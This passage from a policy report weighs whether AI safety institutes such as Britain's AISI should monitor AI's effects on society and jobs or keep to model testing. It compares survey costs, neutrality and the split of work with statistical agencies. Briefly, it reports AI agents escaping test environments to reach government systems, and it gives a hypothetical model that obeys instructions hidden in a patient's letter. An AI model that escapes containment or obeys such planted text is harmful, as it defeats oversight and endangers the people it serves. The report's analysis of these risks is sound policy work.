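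Since then, the group has put more weight on legal powers. In July 2026 it proposed a new, dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms appear. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group praised AISI's technical ability but found that it relied on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. Although the group regretted AISI's renaming, the regulator it now wants is a different remedy from a wider AISI.

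Ministers would say that the gap is smaller than it looks. When Peter Kyle renamed AISI, he told the UK Parliament that his department dealt with bias and free speech, the subjects he had ruled out for the institute. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI in November 2026, which he will chair. A committee of ministers cannot run a survey, but it could order every department to collect the same figures. The gap is a good reason to make somebody responsible for monitoring AI's effects on society as a whole, but it does not by itself make AISI the right choice.

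### 5. Scope

1. The government created AISI to deal with the gravest risks from advanced AI.
2. A permanent loss of human control over society would be among the gravest.
3. People could lose that control even if every model worked as intended.
4. Tests of single models cannot detect such a loss.
5. An institute that only tests models therefore leaves out one route to an outcome it exists to prevent.

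AISI accepted much of this argument in its 2025 plan. It wrote that history shows "the greatest risks from new technologies rarely come from the technology itself" and usually come from how people deploy and adopt it.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on October 12, Narayan (2026) cited a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament passed laws to protect children working in mills and factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that when technology "changes the balance of power in society", the government must protect those who are harmed, and that this takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

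Factory inspection is a closer precedent for monitoring society than for testing models, because inspectors went to the mills where children worked, not only to the workshops that built the machines. A modern equivalent would visit the welfare offices and warehouses where AI is used. Unlike AISI, however, the inspectors had laws to enforce.

Narayan did not propose this role for AISI. He described its staff as experts on AI systems "and how they behave", and gave it a part in developing technical standards. His examples of action against social harms were two measures from ministers: a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s.

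Experts from several institutes have moved closer to the scope argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, made societal resilience one of four main areas of safety research because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. However, it defines resilience mainly as preparing society for failures and misuse, so a society that smoothly handed over its decisions to reliable machines could still count as resilient.

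A skeptic can accept that structural disempowerment would be grave and still doubt that it is likely enough to compete with hacking or biological weapons for AISI's money. The evidence is thinner, partly because nobody has been collecting it. The scope argument also works only if the gap argument does, because an institute charged with preventing a disaster can leave one of the causes to another body, provided that body is actually dealing with it. If ministers gave the job to someone else, AISI could concentrate on models.

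### The International AI Safety Report

Institutes already help produce one regular account of how AI affects society, the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the project. More than 30 independent writers summarize published research. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations then comments on a consolidated draft, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to include. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors, helped write the 2026 edition, as did their critic Tom Davidson.

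AISI's contribution is administrative. It supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 members, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supplied the other five. This shows that a safety institute can support work on AI's social effects without controlling the conclusions.

For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise from the most capable AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept labor markets and human autonomy under the heading of systemic risks. They said they aimed to complement broader assessments, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel, which issued its preliminary report on July 1, 2026 (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

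Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on AI's effects on labor. Studies of Denmark and the United States detected no effect on total employment, but others found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Most researchers had to estimate a job's exposure from its tasks because they lacked data on who was using AI.

The chapter on autonomy is mostly about individuals. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them, and they review research on critical thinking, excessive trust in machines, and AI companions. They mention that organizations can run "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend too much on AI, a remedy that could also serve as a measurement. They treat structural disempowerment, in which losses of individual autonomy would accumulate across economic and political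 systems, mainly as a gap in the evidence. They call this possibility "highly speculative" and write that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring it.

Although it appears regularly, a synthesis like this is not monitoring, because its writers measure nothing themselves and depend on what other people happened to study. They can report that the share of American workers using AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025 only because someone surveyed workers more than once. If the survey stopped, the next edition would have no figure to report. The change of scope between the first two editions was reasonable for a review but would be a serious fault in a statistical series. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so ministers relying on it at the end of 2026 would be using evidence at least a year old.

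The project could still help a monitor by identifying missing measurements and judging which existing ones are sound. Climate science already divides the work this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research every few years, while weather services and other bodies take the temperature readings.

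## The case for keeping institutes to model testing and security

Ministers gave brief reasons in 2025 for limiting safety institutes to security. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that renaming AISI matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". Four months later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Howard Lutnick presented the American change as relief for innovators. A fuller case for a narrow remit starts with the work that only these bodies can do.

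### Comparative advantage

An organization has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing it than others would. AISI might run a better survey of office workers than a university could, but a university cannot test an unreleased model using secret information about who might misuse it. Each month AISI's staff spend on the survey therefore takes a month away from testing that nobody else will do.

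AISI has access to unreleased models and to secret information. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI also works with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. One of its interim directors, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

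This combination helps because testers must choose which attacks to try. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance and attack methods. A team that knows which methods those actors favor can test those methods first, without having to guess as outsiders do.

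Many organizations can study AI's effects on society, and some have a legal duty to deal with its harms. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in October 2025, said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under laws on data protection, competition and equality (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Comparative studies also treat the institutes as specialists. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines an institute as a "state-backed specialised entity", and Araujo and colleagues thought a limited role had kept the first institutes small and quick.

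Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more, but only where it adds "unique value". They propose that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. Inspect, AISI's free software for running model evaluations, could become these firms' standard tool. AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond a security research remit and would take "a conscious political decision".

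They also propose research with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on ways to verify claims about how developers have built and tested their systems, ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do, or both. Traceable agents could also make society easier to monitor, since somebody could count the purchases or official decisions that agents handle.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services. The advice on funding counts against grants like those AISI gave for research on AI and society, which let it learn about workplaces and courts while using little of its staff's time.

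The comparative advantage argument has two weaknesses. First, AISI's special access is less secure than it was. The White House had developers withhold new models for 17 days in the autumn, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Second, many organizations could monitor society, but they might not do it. The argument still works against having AISI run national surveys, which others can do at least as well. It is much weaker against having AISI advise on what to measure, because that advice draws on the same knowledge of unreleased models as its tests do.

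### Capacity

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little spare capacity, and security work is urgent. In 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments and reached government systems, and AISI found that freely available models were catching up with closed ones at hacking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them.

A large recurring survey shows what monitoring a whole population can cost. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, is developing the Transformed Labour Force Survey, a new household survey on employment. ONS's *FOI reference* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the survey's future direct cost at about £33 million a year. DSIT (2025), the technology department at the time, planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next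 four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Paying for a survey of this size would take about 55 percent of the lower figure.

It would also need more people than AISI has. ONS had the equivalent of 320 full-time staff on the survey in July 2025 (ONS's *FOI reference* (2025)), while AISI has about 100 technical staff. After four years and £40.5 million, nobody outside ONS was yet using the results. Costs then rose by £10.6 million in one year, which ONS attributed mainly to changes in the survey's design, including larger samples that needed more interviewers (ONS's *FOI reference* (2026)).

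The US center could not afford anything similar. FedScoop reported that its 2026 appropriation was $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, includes part of a government loan and puts the center's funds for the year at about $15 million. It estimates that even a minimal center, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million. Congress would have to find about $11 million more before the center took on any work on society. The Census Bureau requested $216 million for its current economic statistics in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for the Census Bureau*. That request covers a whole program of business, trade and government statistics, but it is almost 22 times the center's appropriation.

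One reply is that an institute would not need a survey this big. ONS contacted 258,430 households in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate it would contact about a million a year, at a cost of roughly £32 each. To find out once a year how many adults let AI make certain decisions for them, AISI could contact 40,000 households for about £1.3 million. If 13 percent responded, it would have 5,200 answers, enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 1.4 percentage points, assuming that those who responded were typical.

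The table shows what both surveys would cost as a share of each institute's annual funding, using rough exchange rates of $1.30 and A$1.90 to the pound. The Canadian and Singaporean budgets are Weatherall's estimates.

| Institute | Annual funding | Large survey (£33 million) | Small survey (£1.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | 50% | 2% |
| AISI, planned from 2026–27 | £60 million | 55% | 2% |
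| US center | $10 million | 430% | 17% |
| Singapore | A$11 million | 570% | 22% |
| Canada | about A$10 million | 630% | 24% |
| Australia | about A$7.5 million | 840% | 32% |

The small survey would probably cost more than this, because designing a good questionnaire takes as much work for 5,000 people as for 50,000. It might also be wrong by much more than 1.4 points. The 13 percent is the response rate of Britain's existing labor survey in 2023, down from 39 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. The people who don't answer may use AI quite differently from those who do, and contacting more households does not correct for that. American surveys have a similar problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) responded to senators' concern about declining response rates in all survey programs with a report to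 Congress on plans to modernize its main household survey.

The reply therefore mostly succeeds for AISI. AISI could pay for a modest survey, especially since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million. Spread over four years, for example, that would raise its annual budget to £90 million. Most of the survey staff also wouldn't need the skills AISI is short of. About three-quarters of the people working on the ONS survey were in field operations, contacting households, which doesn't require knowing how to break a model's safeguards. AISI would still have to spare a few researchers to design the questions and interpret the answers.

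The capacity argument remains strong for the smaller institutes. Australia's institute would have to spend about a third of its money on one small annual survey, although it has the clearest mandate for such work.

### Neutrality

A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if people of different political views believe it. If an institute reported a month before an election that AI had eliminated 200,000 jobs, the opposition would quote the figure and the government would dispute it. Half of the institute's audience might then distrust a later warning that a new model could help someone shut down a water supply.

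Some social questions depend on values as well as measurement. If a welfare system investigates one ethnic group more often than another, researchers can measure the difference, but they need a view of fairness to judge whether it is bias. Kyle told Parliament that AISI's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

AISI has since moved closer to politics. Computer Weekly reported that after Andy Burnham became prime minister, his government said AISI would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. People would be suspicious of good news about jobs from the prime minister's office, and staff there might hesitate to publish bad news.

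Critics answer that a narrow remit is itself a political choice. The AI Now Institute saw AISI's renaming and its partnership with defense scientists as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. Another critic, quoted by UKAuthority, said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on "inequalities, on jobs and on the environment". The critics are right that ministers made a political choice, but this does little to weaken the case for a narrow remit. Ministers take the blame for leaving inequality out, but the institute would have to defend any disputed finding it published on the subject.

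Security work has not kept the institutes out of politics, which is more damaging to the argument. The White House's request to developers in the autumn turned AISI's access to models into a diplomatic dispute. The US center has a security remit but also orders to resist foreign regulation of American companies, so foreign governments have reason to doubt its neutrality whatever it says about jobs.

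Statistical agencies publish figures that parties fight over, such as unemployment, but they have safeguards that an AI safety institute lacks. ONS answers to a separate statistics regulator and lists eight of that regulator's reviews and reports on its labor statistics between March 2020 and February 2025. AISI could adopt similar rules, but a body inside the prime minister's office would find it hard to make them convincing. The neutrality argument therefore largely holds for jobs, speech and inequality. It is weaker for facts in which no party has an obvious interest, such as how often electricity control room staff reject an AI system's advice.

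### Accountability

In October 2026 the parliamentary magazine *The House* published an article asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. Defenders of a narrow remit think that "understand AI's effects on society" is too vague a purpose to judge an institute by, because almost any paper on AI and people would count as progress and no particular omission would count as failure. Parliament can ask a testing body more definite questions, such as whether it examined the main models before their release and whether it missed a weakness that criminals later used.

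People disagree about what counts as failure even in testing. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that AISI's analysis of models before release "did not prevent" Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualized images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI had no power to prevent this. A security remit does not stay fixed either. If a minister can describe a change of priorities as continuity, as Kyle did in 2025, Parliament will struggle to hold the institute to either the old priorities or the new ones.

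The main problem with the accountability argument is that a broad remit need not be vague. Ministers could require a body to publish, every January, the share of welfare decisions in which officials overruled an AI system. Anyone would notice if the figure did not appear. Outsiders have more trouble judging tests, because institutes keep some results private and a missed danger may stay hidden for years. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give a monitor specific duties, but it does not justify limiting an institute to security.

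### How security depends on the use of AI

An institute that worked only on security would still need to know something about society. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that finding new software weaknesses protects key services only if people can identify the affected systems and fix them. It also expects cheap models from abroad to become widely embedded in the British economy. Suppose AISI discovered that a popular open-weight model would follow instructions hidden in a patient's letter. To warn the right hospitals, it would need to know which ones used the model, whether to summarize letters or to decide who gets an appointment first.

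The government has a similar need in preparing for accidents. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Planning for one requires at least a rough record of where agents operate and which services could continue without them. This is the strongest reply to the case for a narrow remit, because even if institutes should concentrate on security, that work includes some monitoring. But it only justifies monitoring dependence on AI that an attack or breakdown would expose, such as in hospitals and power stations, and not AI's effects on wages or what people read.

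For those subjects, critics of a narrow remit have to argue instead that an unmeasured risk can look like an absent one. AISI can show ministers how fast AI's hacking ability is growing. Nobody can show them a comparable trend in human influence, which makes it harder to argue for money to measure it, so the trend stays unknown. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £165 million for defenses against biological threats, £60 million for a cyber shield and £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in critical systems, but £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry.

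The evidence on hacking and biological weapons is stronger, so the difference does not prove that ministers have misjudged the risks. The government has good reason to pay somebody to measure the risks that are now unmeasured, but that could be a body other than AISI. The Treasury's £10 million a year is a start, but it would cover less than a third of the cost of the new labor survey. The funding's stated subject is jobs and industry, which leaves out how often officials overrule a machine and how voters form their opinions.

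## The case for dividing the work, with the labor market as the example

Governments could also split the work. AI safety institutes would measure what models can do and how people respond to them in experiments. Bodies that already hold data on whole populations, such as statistical offices and tax authorities, would track what happens as people use AI in ordinary life. The institutes could tell these bodies which changes to look for and learn from them which effects had appeared.

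Britain and the United States have both begun to divide the study of AI and jobs in roughly this way, though neither has proposed it as a general approach. Employment is an easy test because governments have collected data on jobs and wages for decades. If the division fails there, it is unlikely to work for public opinion or the exercise of state power, for which there are far fewer official figures.

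### What the United States has assigned and delivered

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration gave this work to the Labor Department and the statistical agencies instead of the US center. It asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effects on jobs with data they already collect. It also directed the Labor Department to establish an AI Workforce Research Hub to lead "a sustained Federal effort" to assess how AI affects jobs and the people who do them. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which offers suggestions for the hub, recommends frequent analyses because some economists expect modest effects in the near term, while others think large ones could arrive within one to five years.

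The Department of Labor has been slow to deliver its AI workforce hub. In March 2026, GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* described the hub mainly as a source of AI literacy tools and hiring guidance. On April 2 the department announced an agreement with the National Science Foundation that includes research on how AI is changing labor markets (Department of Labor, 2026). Later that month Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said the hub would open to the public in "the coming months" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). In June, CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) gave the same timetable.

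Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said in August that the department had made data-sharing agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies, and that it would publish the findings (Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026)). The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, including Walmart, LinkedIn and the personnel software company Workday, but still describes the hub in the future tense. As of early December, more than 16 months after the plan, the department does not appear to have published any findings from the hub.

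### Statistical agencies or the US center

The statistical agencies can obtain records that the US center, which relies on voluntary agreements, cannot. The Census Bureau can legally require businesses to answer some of its surveys. BLS counts jobs using wage records that employers must file for unemployment insurance.

Confidentiality law also favors the statistical agencies. When an agency collects answers under a pledge of confidentiality, federal law forbids it to use them for anything but statistics and makes it a crime for employees to disclose them deliberately. A company could report that AI had led it to stop hiring junior analysts, without worrying that its staff or a regulator would find out. It might be less frank with the center, which works closely with AI developers and security agencies.

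The agencies also have data going back decades, and economists who know its quirks. BLS has calculated workers' share of output since 1947, and the Commerce Department has figures for a similar measure from 1929. Someone who began measuring in 2027 might mistake the usual drop in employment after Christmas for job losses caused by automation.

National employment figures come out every month, but more detailed ones take longer, which is a weakness of official labor statistics. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators for September 2026 covered hiring in the second quarter of 2025. If models improved at the pace AISI has measured for hacking tasks, their ability would double about three times before a change in hiring appeared in the indicators. *Census Bureau Webinar to Present QWI Framework for Tracking State Labor Markets* (2026) reports that BLS has moved its state-level data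 on job openings from monthly to annual releases, so the Census Bureau has offered its quarterly indicators as an alternative.

Occupation codes also do not record AI use. A paralegal who used to write contracts and now approves an AI system's drafts keeps the same code, so a count of paralegals would miss the change. Republican Senator Jim Banks complained in July that labor statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that standard data can miss new jobs that technologies create. The Census Bureau does ask businesses whether they use AI, but a yes from a company with 5,000 employees does not show which of them use it or for what.

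Moving the work to the Labor Department does not take it out of politics either. Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. The Senate confirmed a BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, as commissioner in August 2026. Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trust BLS, whose survey response rates have also fallen sharply. He expects AI mostly to change jobs and create new ones. He may be right, but he will oversee the evidence, and it is awkward that he has already said publicly what he expects it to show.

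Labor economists also know little about models that developers have not released, and a body that tests those models could help. Sonderling admitted that "the government does not have the data" and turned to large companies for it. His department will therefore depend partly on the same developers as the safety institutes, although employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo have less reason than OpenAI to make AI look good.

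The center could not fix falling response rates or supply 80 years of earlier figures, so these weaknesses are a better argument for helping the agencies than for replacing them. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Banks and Democrat John Hickenlooper, would provide some of that help. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require the department to monitor how workers move between affected jobs. The department would also develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate. The center already builds benchmarks, so unless the two departments cooperate, they could produce competing lists of what AI can do.

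### AISI's productivity pilot

Britain has tried a closer form of cooperation. In January 2026 the government created an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs and to advise on when to intervene, Learning News reported. The Institute for the Future of Work had recommended such a unit in a review completed a year earlier. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) said that existing evidence did not clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. Part of the unit's research team worked inside AISI, and one of the unit's first products was a pilot study that AISI published on February 2.

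AISI's *AI and the future of work* examines how much AI raises productivity on common work tasks. It uses O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations, which divides jobs into activities that many occupations share. From each of O*NET's four broad categories of activity, the researchers chose the activity found in the most occupations and designed a realistic task for it that required no specialist knowledge.

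The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants, and randomly assigned them tasks. One group could use a leading language model from early 2025 and the other could not. Everyone received a short tutorial. AI graders scored the answers against a rubric for each task, and people graded some of the answers as a check.

| Activity | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
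|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices, parts and equipment | 23% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organizing, planning and prioritizing work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | No clear change | 42% lower | 102% higher |
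| All four | 25% higher | No clear change | 61% higher |

AI may have had an effect even where the study found "no clear change." If the researchers divided participants evenly, each task had only about 60 people with AI and 60 without it. Together, the overall gains in quality and points per minute imply that people with AI also finished about 22 percent faster, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

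AISI suggests that AI didn't help with planning because the task was open-ended, whereas the other three had more definite answers. Another possible explanation is that unreliable grading hid a real improvement. Human and AI graders agreed least on the planning task, with a score of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others.

IFOW, its academic network and experts from Educate Ventures helped AISI design and validate the tasks, and Prolific supplied the participants. AISI also credits Frontier Economics, Revealing Reality and Faculty AI as collaborators but does not specify their roles. The new unit contributed mainly a policy purpose.

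No partner supplied data on the population, so the pilot belongs to the institute's half of the division. Its results don't measure how many British workers use AI or what happens to their pay. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say whether gains on isolated tasks would make whole occupations much more productive. It planned to add more activities and to test AI agents on the same tasks with minimal human input. Testing agents would reveal more about human influence, because a worker who produces 25 percent better reports with AI still has a job, but may lose it if an agent can write equally good reports alone. By late October, however, AISI had listed no further study of productivity or jobs among its updates.

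### A separate British institute for AI economics

One reason may be that the government moved the work. In June 2026 it established an AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department, which absorbed the Future of Work Unit and its program. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute will gather evidence and build scenarios of AI's effects on productivity, labor markets and growth. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. The institute will also consider whether regions, income groups and generations share the gains, which addresses part of Davidson's concern that good total figures could hide a concentration of income.

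The government modeled its new economics institute on AISI, as a specialist institute inside government that hires outside experts, instead of giving AISI the subject. It also told the new institute to avoid duplicating work that others could do as well or better. This is close to the division of work in principle, but the economics institute doesn't hold population data. It will "explore" what data the tax authority and ONS could make available. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn will continue a data partnership it had with the unit.

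Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to share insights about how people use AI in Britain, but they did not commit to sharing particular data. The UK government says that any one company sees only part of the picture, which is a good reason to involve several. The government says the institute is modelled on AISI but does not name AISI as a partner. The institute's economists might therefore learn about a new model's abilities no earlier than the public does, unless the two institutes arrange otherwise.

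### What the employment figures can and cannot show

Even good statistics may not reveal how much of a change AI caused. In November 2026 researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had roughly 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that their growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly cut back on hiring rather than laid people off.

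The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also have contributed. Their subtitle, given by the Burning Glass Institute as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", does not include this caveat. RAISE US is not neutral, since it exists to help workers adapt to AI and its backers include AI companies (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026).

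The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown a third of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the gap would be about half as large. The timing is also a problem, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had had time to reorganize around it.

Comparisons between groups provide better evidence. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in industries where AI use is widespread, but barely changed across the wider economy. High interest rates affect every industry, so they are a less convincing explanation for that difference. But some industries that use AI heavily, such as software, also hired unusually fast in 2021 and might have cut back on beginners anyway.

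Researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to compare people of different ages in the same occupations. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, they found that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, had declined since late 2022, while employment of their older colleagues held steady or grew. The comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in an occupation equally, but not the possibility that firms short of money stop recruiting beginners first.

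Other evidence points to small effects. AI News (2026) reported in February on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 90 percent of firms said AI had not measurably changed their number of employees over three years. But executives may not count a job they never advertised as one lost to AI.

Australia's employment department found that from November 2022 to February 2026 employment grew by 5.6 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. It estimated that employment in exposed occupations was about 2 percent below the earlier trend, but warned that the estimate depended on modeling choices (Neely, 2026, *Australia's first government study of AI and jobs*). Australia's safety institute has a mandate to monitor AI's effects on society, but the employment department, which has the labor market expertise,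 did this study.

#### Labor's share of income

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to profits, rent and interest. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) calls the labor share a barometer of whether labor or capital has the upper hand. The measure is one of the more promising indicators of structural disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as the economy needs their work less.

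Workers' share of US income has fallen to a record low. They received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on track to be the first since 1929 in which they received less than half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which defines the share differently, put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter.

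Most of the decline came before AI could do much office work. Scheid (2026) reports that the share, by the BLS measure, averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent from 2020 onwards, and attributes part of the latest fall to AI adoption. GDN Online cites older causes, including weaker unions and globalization. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind today's record profits largely predate the AI boom and came from earlier automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*).

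AI can also lower the labor share without replacing anyone. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 in income. If AI chipmakers then earn an extra $5 in profit while employment and pay stay the same, the labor share falls from 55 to 52.4 percent.

A monitor would not always need to establish what caused a change. If governments come to depend more on taxing profits and less on taxing wages, they have less reason to listen to workers, whether AI or globalization caused the shift. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since a rule about AI at work would do little against a decline that began with weaker unions.

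#### Data that would separate AI from other causes

Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center think tank, told senators in July that the government should link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages (Roll Call). Researchers could then compare accounting firms that adopted AI in early 2026 with similar firms that faced the same interest rates but did not adopt it. If junior hiring fell only at the adopters, and only after they adopted AI, then AI would be the likelier cause. Researchers would also need data from several earlier years, because firms already cutting costs may be more inclined to buy AI.

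Palagashvili also asked that employers include workers' occupations in the wage records they file, so that economists could see which jobs were shrinking. She also wanted a timely count of new one-person businesses, since a copywriter who leaves an agency to work alone with AI disappears from its payroll but may earn more than before. The PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but these disclosures would miss the pattern the Burning Glass researchers describe, in which companies cut hiring but lay off few people.

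A safety institute could add the date on which models became able to do the work. Suppose companies stopped recruiting junior bookkeepers in 2023 and no model could keep accounts reliably until 2025. Something other than AI probably started the decline, unless employers were acting on what they expected AI to do. Statistical agencies cannot produce such dates, but institutes routinely record similar ones when they test new models.

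### What a working division needs

The two sides first need a shared list of tasks. O*NET is a reasonable start, but the four activities AISI chose occur in all 412 of Britain's official occupational groups. This suits an experiment because the results apply widely, but it gives statisticians little help in deciding which groups to monitor. To help them decide, AISI would have to test activities that matter a great deal in some jobs and hardly at all in others. Statisticians would also need to know how much of each job those activities take up.

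Data-sharing rules have to protect confidential information held by both the institute and the statistical office. An institute may have promised a developer not to discuss an unreleased model, and a statistical office is not allowed to hand over a company's survey answers. They could avoid most of this problem by sharing conclusions instead of records. AISI could advise ONS to start measuring how well insurance clerks work without AI, without naming the model that prompted the advice, and ONS could send back totals that don't identify any company.

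One institution also has to lead. For jobs, the obvious candidate in Britain is the AI Economics Institute. The American arrangement is more awkward because the Labor Department leads, while the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the US center all belong to the Commerce Department.

The lead body should publish a joint report on a fixed date each year, with the test results beside the employment figures. Readers could learn from any disagreement between the two. If agents could do most of a claims handler's tasks but insurers still employed as many handlers, for example, either insurers were slow to adopt AI or the tests missed an important part of the job. The UK government has promised only to publish "selected analysis" from its economics institute, which would let officials leave out a year with inconvenient results.

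### Effects that cross departments

The main objection to dividing the work is that some effects would be no department's responsibility. In a welfare office, for example, caseworkers might gradually stop questioning an AI system's decisions. The statistical office would count the same number of caseworkers, the welfare ministry would find that claims were moving faster, and AISI would report that the model performed well in tests. All three findings would be accurate and reassuring, but nobody would have counted the decisions that caseworkers still made themselves.

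Even a well-run AI Economics Institute would probably miss this. It studies productivity, labor markets and growth, which cover much of the economic part of structural disempowerment but not the state or culture. It also can't order the welfare ministry to collect anything. The labor market is unusual because governments built a statistical system for it long before AI. No comparable system records how much influence citizens have over officials or how they form political opinions.

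Supporters of dividing the work can reply that the lead body could be required to find and fill the gaps, starting with how often officials overrule AI. This would work if ministers gave it the authority to demand figures from every department. Without that authority, the objection is convincing for most effects outside employment, because specialists can divide only work that somebody is already doing. For jobs, dividing the work is clearly better than having an AI safety institute build its own labor statistics.

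## Whether skill in testing models carries over to measuring society

Dividing the work makes sense only if an AI safety institute can contribute to the study of society. AISI's staff are good at building tests, running them on models and judging whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. People who measure a population use much of the same statistics, but they work under very different conditions.

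### How the two kinds of measurement differ

| | Testing a model | Measuring society |
|---|---|---|
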